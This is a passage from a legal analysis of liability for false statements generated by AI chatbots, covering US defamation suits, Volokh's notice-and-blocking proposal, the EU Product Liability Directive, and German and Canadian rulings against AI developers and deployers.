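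Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also accept that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, but they argue that the legal standard should therefore change. If liability depends on intention, they warn, the use of AI might become immune from it. They propose that courts apply objective standards, which measure conduct against a benchmark such as reasonable care and require no evidence of what anyone thought. Responsibility would rest with the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use the programs.

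In Ayres and Balkin's copyright example, a court would ask whether the company had put enough effort into reducing the risk of infringement, rather than examine each output. If it had, they would treat the company's practices as fair use. For fabricated output, a court would similarly apply something like the Hand test once to the whole product, instead of hearing a separate dispute about each false answer.

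The proposal would change little for the client's negligence claim over the missed deadline, because courts already apply an objective standard to it. For claims by public figures, the Constitution is an obstacle. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that AI output deserves as much protection as a newspaper's, because the company is trying to give reliable answers and readers benefit from them. If he is right, a legislature could not replace actual malice with reasonable care. Volokh notes that Balkin has elsewhere compared AI output to commercial advertising, which US law protects less, especially when it is false. If courts accepted that comparison, public figures might be able to rely on an objective standard too.

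### What a developer knows in advance

Developers that test their models know roughly how often the answers will be false, but US courts have mostly refused to treat such statistical knowledge as intent. A company that builds skyscrapers knows some workers will probably get hurt over the years, but it does not intend their injuries. If statistical knowledge counted as intent, every large carmaker would be committing intentional wrongs.

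The actual malice test is stricter still, because the knowledge must concern the statement itself. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output the journalist received "would probably be false". Plaintiffs could rely on the word "probably" when a model's error rate is high. A model that gets 1% of deadlines wrong is probably right about any given one. But suppose a developer's tests show that its model invents a conviction six times in ten when asked about the criminal record of someone who has none. The developer then knows, before anyone asks the question, that such an answer is more likely false than true, and a plaintiff could argue that releasing the feature was reckless.

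A developer might avoid this problem by not running the test. US law has a doctrine against deliberate ignorance, but it is narrow. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a finding of malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that could have cleared the man it was about to accuse. The Court called this "purposeful avoidance of the truth", but confirmed that failing to investigate is not enough on its own. A developer that never tests its model on criminal records has avoided nothing as specific as those tapes, although a complaint from the person harmed can change that.

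### Volokh's notice-and-blocking rule

In March 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT about a public figure he calls R.R. According to Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT answered that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and supported this with an invented Reuters quotation. *Large Libel Models* (Volokh, 2023) examines what liability should follow from such answers.

The draft describes what should happen if R.R. writes to the company to point out that the quotation appears in no publication and that there is no record of a prosecution. An employee can check both with a quick search. Somebody at the company then knows that the statement is false, or at least probably false. The company could add the statement to a list of blocked claims and use a filter to check each answer against the list before the user sees it, without changing the model. If the company does not act fairly promptly and the model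 repeats the statement, the company is publishing it with knowledge or recklessness.

The Volokh Conspiracy supports the rule by comparing AI companies to bookshops. A bookshop's staff neither write nor edit the books, yet the shop can be liable if it keeps selling one after learning that it contains a libel. The comparison answers the objection that no employee of the AI company wrote the false statement.

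The company would need to take only reasonable steps, which would protect it against a claim of knowing defamation. Volokh concedes that a filter would miss some reworded versions and block some innocent sentences. He would still make the company prove that a workable filter is impossible, because its models can perform much harder language tasks. He is inclined not to make it investigate genuine disputes, such as when a chatbot accurately reports a credible newspaper's accusation and the accused says the newspaper got it wrong. Because the filter is separate from the model, the company could keep using the list after replacing the model.

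### Starbuck v. Google

On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court allowed a public figure to try to prove malice partly by showing that Google had notice of his complaints. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, complained on X in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. He tagged Google's chief executive, and an employee contacted him the same day. He complained again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

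His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs that appeared after both letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to the complaint, Google's AI generated claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a conviction for assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four of the outputs placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google did not argue that any of this was true. Google had merged Bard into its newer Gemini system more than a year before the first output, although Claims Journal describes the suit as about Bard.

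Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, malice or damage. At this stage a Delaware court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Judge Adams denied the motion in full.

Adams applied the rule that when a plaintiff sues an organisation, malice must be "brought home" to the individuals responsible for the publication. Showing that Google as an organisation had received the information would not be enough. One way Starbuck might succeed, she said, was to show that the letters had identified the same 22 claims and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She had no evidence that this had happened. Neither side had given her the letters, so she did not know which statements they mentioned. All 22 outputs came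 after the letters, so the letters could have identified the same claims only if the AI had already been making them.

Google also objected that the letters had gone to lawyers rather than engineers. Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the output, because creating and managing an AI tool is a team effort. If only engineers' knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints away from them.

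Starbuck also relied on text in which Google's AI stated that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles out this theory of malice, which Adams called "sensational" but would not disregard before discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence. The text is weak evidence because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record can invent these claims too. As Google pointed out, Starbuck asks the court to disbelieve what the AI wrote about him but believe its statements about the bias and the number of users. Google's internal messages and usage logs would be far more reliable, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

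Adams also counted the AI's invented sources in Starbuck's favour, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of malice. That inference makes sense for reporters, who know when they have made up a source, but when a model makes one up, possibly nobody at the company knows.

Adams did not decide the most basic question, whether AI output can be defamatory at all, because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can. She also left open whether Google's warnings defeat the claim, since she had no evidence of which warnings users saw. Starbuck must still prove that other people received the outputs and that responsible individuals at Google acted with malice. The ruling may also have limited influence in other states, since the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), which introduces a discussion between Volokh and Jane Bambauer, calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually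 permissive".

A similar claim has partly survived in federal court, where a complaint must be plausible and not merely conceivable. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says that he complained several times and that Google privately apologised. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene must prove actual malice.

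Keene's amended complaint, filed in October, alleges that an Overview repeated the life sentence on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint. If true, this is very close to the situation Volokh had in mind. Keene also objects to newer Overviews that called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". His 2025 complaints are weaker evidence of knowledge about those, because knowing that one accusation is false does not mean knowing that the model will invent a different one.

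### Wolf River Electric and private plaintiffs

Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, lists questions that *Walters* left open, including what happens when readers believe the output and when the plaintiff can tie it to concrete losses. The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, raises both. In September 2024, its executives found that Google's AI was stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land, there was no such lawsuit, and none of the four sources the AI cited mentioned Wolf River. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claims. The company has documented $388,000 in cancelled contracts and estimates its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

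Private plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove only negligence, so Wolf River could win without proving that anyone at Google knew the claim was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case much stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business.

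Google's knowledge could still affect how much Wolf River recovers. When a statement involves a matter of public concern, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for proven harm. Wolf River has also claimed damages that a court would presume without proof, and it might need to show actual malice to recover them. Google says it acted quickly to fix the error, but PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, still produced the claim about a lawsuit. That could support an argument for malice as well as negligence.

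The suit, *LTL LED v. Google*, is back in Minnesota state court. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but a federal judge returned it in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for the move. No ruling on whether Google was at fault has been reported since then.

### Deceit by chatbot

Defamation protects the person a false statement describes. In the deadline example, the harm came from the adviser believing a false statement, and English law's intent-based claim for that is deceit. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's conditions for applying deceit to a chatbot's false statements. The developer or user must have intended the AI to produce the false output, or been reckless about whether it was true, and must also have intended someone to believe it.

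A company that instructs its chatbot to tell customers that a product is nearly sold out, when the warehouse is full, would meet both conditions. The developer of the model behind the adviser's research assistant probably would not. English courts have held since 1889 that recklessness in deceit means making a statement without caring whether it is true, and that an honest belief in the statement is a defence even if the belief was careless. This test is hard to apply to a developer that had no belief about the "60 days". But a developer that trains its model for accuracy and warns users about errors has good evidence that it did care. A developer that knew most of a tool's citations were false, and kept selling it as a reliable source of law, would be at much greater risk of liability.

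### Whether a notice rule rewards not looking

A notice rule, like any correction after a complaint, helps people whom a system keeps describing falsely more than it helps the adviser's client. But even for those people, it gives developers little reason to look for errors before someone complains. Suppose a chatbot makes damaging false accusations against 1,000 people in a year, and each person loses $50,000 if the accusation continues. Of these, 100 find out and complain after losing $20,000 each. A developer that immediately blocks those 100 accusations owes nothing, although the 1,000 people have lost $47 million in total. A $5 million testing programme that prevented half of the accusations would have saved the victims about $23.5 million, so the Hand test would require it. Under the notice rule, it would save the developer only the cost of handling 50 complaints.

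Testing could even make the developer's legal position worse. If the tests find false accusations and the developer removes them, it loses only the cost of testing. But if they show that the model often invents convictions and no affordable repair exists, the test report becomes evidence that the staff had doubts, while a competitor that never ran the tests has no such report. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating risks is therefore stronger here than under negligence, where a court can also hold the failure to test against the developer.

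A notice rule may also encourage companies to block true statements. Checking a complaint takes staff time, and a company risks a lawsuit if it leaves a false accusation in place but usually risks nothing by suppressing a true one. A politician who was convicted of a crime might be able to get the conviction removed from a chatbot's answers just by complaining.

These problems matter more if notice is the only route to liability. The James Madison Institute (2025) proposes requiring it for every claim. US law protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. Under the proposal, an AI company would count as the provider of defamatory fabricated output only if several conditions held, including that it unreasonably failed to act after adequate notice. Wolf River could then lose even if Google had been careless from the start, as long as Google responded reasonably to Wolf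 River's complaint. Volokh's rule would still let private plaintiffs sue for negligence, so a developer would have reason to search for false statements about them before anyone complained. It would have less reason to search for false statements about public figures, who must prove actual malice.

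## Strict liability: products, information and one's own statements

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer was careless or that its staff knew anything, the questions that decided *Walters v. OpenAI*. But lawyers call several different rules "strict", and those rules lead to very different results for fabricated output.

The broadest form of strict liability would make a developer pay for any harm that its model's false answers cause. The client who missed the deadline would have to prove only that the invented "60 days" led to the loss. US courts apply a rule of this kind to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and in *Walters* Judge Cason refused to let negligence turn into such a rule. Product liability is narrower. It also requires no proof of carelessness, but a manufacturer pays only if its product was defective and the law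 covers that kind of harm. A court order to stop repeating a false statement may also need no proof of fault, but it brings no compensation. Such an order could help the builder whom a chatbot accuses of fraud whenever a customer asks, but not the client, who has already missed the deadline.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law with AI in mind. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A chatbot already on the market by that date stays under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it.

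EU directives take effect through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them. Until a country enacts the directive, an injured person there ordinarily cannot sue a company under it. Germany's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), had its first reading on 4 March 2026. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives 9 December as its planned starting date. The bill adds software and AI to the definition of a product, as McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* explains.

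The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside any business. If a company builds an exempt model into a health chatbot that it sells, an injured patient can claim against the company but not the model's author.

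A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, regardless of the injured person's own expectations. They must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. A chatbot that is merely useless for legal research is not defective, because the test concerns safety rather than quality. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the notices that helped OpenAI and the company in Hangzhou would carry less weight under this test.

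Patients rarely have the evidence to show what is wrong with a model. Once a claimant has made the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include documents that the developer has to compile for the purpose, such as a table of its error rates on questions about drug doses. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

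- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. But the claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how an AI system works, which few patients could do. A developer also gains less by avoiding tests than it would under a notice rule, because a product can be defective even if the developer didn't know about the defect.

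A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence looks weak for fabricated output, because developers themselves publish research on the problem. A developer also can't rely on the fact that nobody yet knows how to remove the defect, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered it. A developer that controls a model through updates can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after release.

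### Deadlines, doses and accusations under the directive

The client with the missed deadline cannot recover under the directive. It provides compensation to individuals for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and according to its preamble, pure economic loss should not trigger liability. The client must therefore rely on national contract and negligence law. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove.

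The directive covers the kind of harm suffered by the patient who took ten times the right dose. Compensation would include medical costs and lost income, as well as pain and suffering where national law allows it. The company could not exclude liability in its terms of use. If a doctor prescribed the dose without checking it, the patient could still recover the full amount from the company, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what the company owes. A court could reduce the award if the patient was at fault, for example by taking the tablets after a pharmacist had objected.

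The builder's position is almost as bad as the client's. The builder cannot recover for lost customers, which are a financial loss, or for damage to reputation, which is not a protected interest. If the building firm is a company, it cannot claim at all, because only natural persons can. The owner might have a claim if they developed a medically recognised psychological illness, which counts as personal injury, but they would still have to show that a false accusation makes a chatbot unsafe.

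If a chatbot invents a command that wipes a home computer's hard drive, the directive covers the loss of the family photographs on it but not of files that the owner also used for work.

Walters, Liang, Li, Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River all complained of damage to their finances or reputation, so the directive would have helped them little. It matters for fabricated output mainly when that output is medical or other safety advice.

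### The product and the information in it

Even the patient's claim could fail under recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the directive. It states that information is not a product and that product liability should not apply to the content of media files or e-books. A wrong dose given by a chatbot is information, but it is also the output of running software, and the same recital explains that software can cause damage "through its execution". The directive is too new for any court to have decided which description prevails.

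US courts have faced a similar problem with books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), foragers who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill and sued its publisher. According to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024), the appeals court separated a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. It dismissed the product liability claims, and later courts did the same in cases about travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books.

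The *Winter* court had to distinguish earlier rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products. It reasoned that a chart is a tool a pilot uses directly, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might belong with the charts. In one of the chart cases, the written figures were correct, and the error was in the chart's design, which showed two views of the approach to an airport at misleadingly different scales.

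The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Krone* (C-65/20) in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who kept it on for about three hours suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and had no connection with the newspaper as a physical object.

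When a chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the injury comes from believing a false statement, as it did with the newspaper in *Krone*. But the chatbot's mistake arises from the operation of the software itself, whereas the newspaper's press accurately printed a text that was already wrong. On that view, *Krone* does not protect the developer. The objection is that the same advice would then carry strict liability if it came from a chatbot but not from a columnist, even though the reader's injury is the same. The argument for treating the answer as part of the product seems strongest for a dosing tool, which people use much as pilots use charts. It is weaker for a general chatbot that explains how heart drugs work.

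### Whether a chatbot is a product

Sharkey mentions an AI system that misidentified a poisonous mushroom and put someone in hospital, and doubts that liability should depend on whether its output was more like a chart or a book. She would instead ask whether the reasons for strict product liability apply: mass production, a risk of widespread harm, difficulty of proof, the need for deterrence and the ability to spread losses. Under that approach, ChatGPT would probably be a product, because its developer offers the same underlying system to everyone. A model tailored to a single law firm's work would look more like a service.

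Under that distinction, strict liability for a wrong dose could apply to a general chatbot but not to a hospital's custom-built one, even though patients have more reason to trust the hospital's.

US courts have disagreed over whether product liability applies to harm from social media, a related technology. A California state court rejected product liability partly because each user experiences a platform differently. A federal court in the same state considered whether each platform feature was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression, and allowed claims about features such as endless feeds to proceed.

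In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied a similar distinction to a chatbot. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with an AI character. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. This was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

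When output is fabricated, the Florida approach favours plaintiffs who complain about a missing safeguard. A claim that the chatbot gave a false dose sounds like a complaint about expression, while a claim that the app answers dose questions without consulting a drug database is about design. Almost any false answer can be described either way, so the result may depend on how the plaintiff's lawyer drafts the complaint.

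English law is currently clearer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods. The UKJT reads the Act as typically covering AI only inside a tangible product, as reported in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Most chatbots are unlikely to count as "goods", according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A patient could therefore have a strict liability claim if AI inside an infusion pump gave the tenfold dose, but not if a website recommended it.

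Parliament may remove that difference. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation that opened on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products, however the customer receives them. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

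### What makes a fabricating model defective

If a chatbot is a product, a court still has to decide what kind of defect it has. US law is strictest about manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its blueprint. The usual example is a bottle with a hairline crack, and the company is liable for the injury even if it took great care in making the bottle. A complaint about a fabricated answer is more naturally about design, though a plaintiff might compare the answer to the cracked bottle. No blueprint specifies the right answer to every question, and a model that fabricates is usually working the way its developer built it.

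Critics can object that strict liability has become negligence under another name. Most US courts judge designs by what Sharkey calls a "negligence-inflected" test, which weighs a design's benefits against its risks. An influential 1998 restatement of US law also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, although few courts have adopted that requirement. To show that a chatbot's design was defective, the patient would in practice have to show that a further safeguard was worth its cost, as under the Hand test.

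Suppose a health chatbot answers one million dose questions a year and its false answers injure 500 patients, who lose $20,000 each. These losses total $10 million, or $10 per question. Checking every answer against an official drug database would prevent half of the injuries, reducing losses by $5 per question. The table shows who would bear the losses if courts apply each rule accurately and the developer chooses whatever is cheapest for it.

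| Cost of the check per question | Risk-benefit test for defect | Liability for any harm caused |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | Developer installs the check; 250 injured patients bear $5 million | Developer installs the check and pays $5 million to 250 injured patients |
| $6 | Developer omits the check; 500 injured patients bear $10 million | Developer omits the check and pays $10 million to 500 injured patients |

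In this example, the developer makes the same decision about the check under both rules, but the patients' position differs. Under the risk-benefit test, their position is the same as under negligence.

Sharkey replies that product liability directs attention to the product and away from the "often-opaque practices" of developers. The patient does not have to find out who decided to leave out the check, or why. This is a real advantage, but a modest one in the United States, because the patient would still need an expert, as Walters did, to explain what a better design would have cost and prevented.

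The reply is stronger under the EU directive, because the cost of a safer design is not among the circumstances it lists. The 250 patients whom the check would not have saved might still win, if the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot sold for dosing will never recommend ten times the right dose. The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. This counters one of the Hangzhou court's reasons for requiring fault, that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control their output.

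Reasonableness still plays some part. A judge has to decide what the public is "entitled" to expect, and could hold that nobody is entitled to a chatbot that is always right. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so a patient could not win merely by pointing to Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of wrong answers. A company that presents its product as a medical tool raises the level of safety that patients can expect, while the developer of a general chatbot has more room to argue that occasional errors are normal.

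The presumption for obvious malfunctions raises the same difficulty. Recommending ten times the correct dose seems at least as bad a failure as an exploding bottle, and because the directive does not require carelessness, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that even a careful developer's model sometimes fabricates. But the developer could argue that a system designed to predict plausible text has not malfunctioned when it predicts something false. If courts accept that argument, patients will have to rely on one of the other presumptions, but if courts reject it, developers could become liable for nearly any harm caused by dangerous medical answers.

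One successful claim could also help later ones. The preamble allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every user of a hosted model version uses essentially the same product, so a finding of defect in one patient's case might support claims by others. The developer would presumably reply that a flaw in the model's answers about heart drugs does not prove a flaw in its answers about antibiotics.

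### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The ruling offers a way to help someone in the builder's position without treating AI output as a product. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability much less so.

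The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, searches that combined the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced overviews beginning "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overviews described subscription traps, frequent changes of name and links to other dubious companies. Their leading source was a law firm's article that did not mention the claimants.

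The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Germany's highest civil court has held that search engines need not check the pages they link to and become responsible only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the main reasons.

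One reason was that the overview put the results into its own words, arranged them under its own headings and advised readers what to do. Another, more important for fabricated output, was that it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court attributed those claims to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms. The court also reasoned that victims could not sue the linked websites over statements those websites had never made, so limiting Google's duties to obvious violations would often have left victims without a remedy.

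The court also thought that Google could check an overview more easily than it could check the internet, because it would only have to compare the text with the pages it was based on. People can search the web without overviews, so a duty to check overviews would not threaten search engines the way a duty to check every linked page would.

The court rejected Google's argument that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges added that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if readers had to check every link. But they noted that the overview itself did not indicate that it might be unreliable, so the ruling does not decide whether a prominent warning beside the text would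 have changed the outcome.

The judges gave free speech less weight than it has in Volokh's analysis of American law. They accepted that Google can rely on freedom of expression, but regarded the overview mainly as a commercial service, because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's conviction. They also required Google to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and found that negative customer reviews from unknown people were not enough to do so.

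Google may no longer repeat eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The publishers lost on two other statements, including one that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not think this allegation harmed their reputation enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

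Newer overviews no longer made the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still granted a preliminary injunction, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty and could not rule out that its system would generate the accusations again. The ruling was not yet final when DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reported that Google would appeal.

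### Where German law still requires fault

The injunction did not require fault. The judges explained that section 1004 of the German Civil Code requires only that someone has caused an unlawful interference with another's rights. They did not decide whether Google had a duty to check an overview before anyone complained, since the publishers had complained twice. The ruling may therefore require notice, but unlike under Volokh's rule, the complainant would not have to show that anyone at Google knew the statement was false.

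By contrast, section 823 of the same code allows damages only against someone who acted intentionally or negligently. The publishers did not seek damages in these proceedings. If they did, they would have a reasonable argument for the period after 2 February, when Google had their complaint and the claims continued to appear. For the January overviews, they would have to show that Google should have found the error by itself. The court's remark that Google could compare its text with the sources would help them.

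Fault also matters if Google breaks the order. German courts impose these fines only for culpable violations, so Google would not be fined for a repetition it could not have prevented. But a company that knows exactly which claims it must not repeat will find it hard to show that it did everything it could. Volokh's list of blocked statements would be an obvious precaution.

The order would stop the accusation against the builder but would not bring back the customers who had already left. It would also cost the developer little compared with damages, unless the false statement reappeared. The reasoning fits Google especially well because Google both offers the overviews and controls the AI behind them. A company that puts another developer's model on its website offers the answers without controlling the algorithms, so a court would have to decide whether offering the answers or controlling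 the algorithms matters more.

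## Deployers and what their chatbots tell people

The Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own content, but many companies with a chatbot on their website use a model that another company trained. When the chatbot invents a refund rule, the company can argue that it never made the statement, because nobody on its staff wrote or saw the answer. Courts have been unreceptive to this argument so far, although there have been few rulings and the sums have been small.

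### How a chatbot's answer becomes the company's statement

An AI system is not a legal person, so the injured party has to attribute the false statement to someone who is. A&O Shearman explains that, in the UKJT's view, a claim for negligent misstatement generally requires that a person or company made the statement, had someone make it on their behalf, or adopted it. A developer is unlikely to be treated as making statements to an airline's customers just because the airline uses its model. The airline probably is if it presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority, for instance by putting its logo above the chat window and inviting questions about refunds.

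A company can more easily deny that a chatbot's answers are its own statements if it clearly labels them as AI output and disclaims any review of them. Even then, it may have implied something about how it developed or tested the tool, or how accurate the tool is. An answer from the adviser's research assistant about a tribunal's time limit is less obviously the legal-information company's own statement than an answer about the company's subscription prices would be. The adviser might do better to argue that the company implied it had tested the tool on deadlines.

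Adoption is clearest when an employee reads a chatbot's answer and forwards it to a customer, but a German court has found it where apparently nobody at the company had read the answer. On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user of the social network X that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. The Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim, finding that xAI had at least adopted it by presenting it on the Grok account (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI also developed the model, but the court relied on its role as operator of the account, and a company that runs a similar account on another developer's model has the same role. The order is weak authority because it was preliminary and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true.

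For defamation, the UKJT asks whether a company "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company is more likely to meet that test if it manually reviews the output first, or if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. If only the first factor counted, companies could lower their legal risk by not reading what their systems write. The second factor limits this, since a news site that posts AI-written articles unread has still chosen to publish them.

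### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after the trip.

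Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window.

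Once the statement was attributed to the airline, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The duty came from the relationship between a business and its customer, so Moffatt could recover a purely economic loss. Rivers also found the reliance reasonable because he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Clicking the link would have taken Moffatt a minute, but every later customer would have had to do the same, whereas the airline could correct the chatbot once for all of them.

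Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced tickets would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The tribunal's finding of carelessness is the least supported part of its decision. The tribunal did not identify any test or safeguard that Air Canada should have used, and the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within days of the ruling, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A deployer that brought records of careful testing might well avoid a finding of negligence, but the chatbot's statement would probably still be treated as the deployer's own.

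The ruling also does not require companies to keep every promise their chatbots make. Moffatt won compensation for relying on false information about an existing policy. Liang, by contrast, wanted the Hangzhou court to enforce an offer that the company had not authorised its chatbot to make. A car dealer that sets up a chatbot to quote prices would find it harder to deny that it had authorised an offer. In 2026, a BMW dealer in Toronto reinstated its chatbot's mistaken offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's used car. According to The Drive, it did so after a call from CBC News, and no court was involved.

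### The specialists in Hamm

A German appeal-level court has examined the same question in much more detail, in a case about the cosmetic clinic Aesthetify. The clinic's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, have their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the clinic's chatbot whether the directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. Asked again in different words, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

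The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under the law against misleading commercial practices and has published the judgment of 12 May 2026. The clinic made nearly every argument open to a deployer that uses someone else's technology, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected them all:

- The chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided on the answers. The court replied that a company can act through software, as Germany's highest civil court had held in 2021 about a program that drafts contracts.
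- An outside firm had built and configured it. The clinic had to answer for that firm too.
- It drew only on the clinic's own web pages, which contained no false titles. The court considered the clinic responsible for the answers all the same.
- Consumers know that chatbots make mistakes. The judges thought that many people trust machines more than humans, and that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

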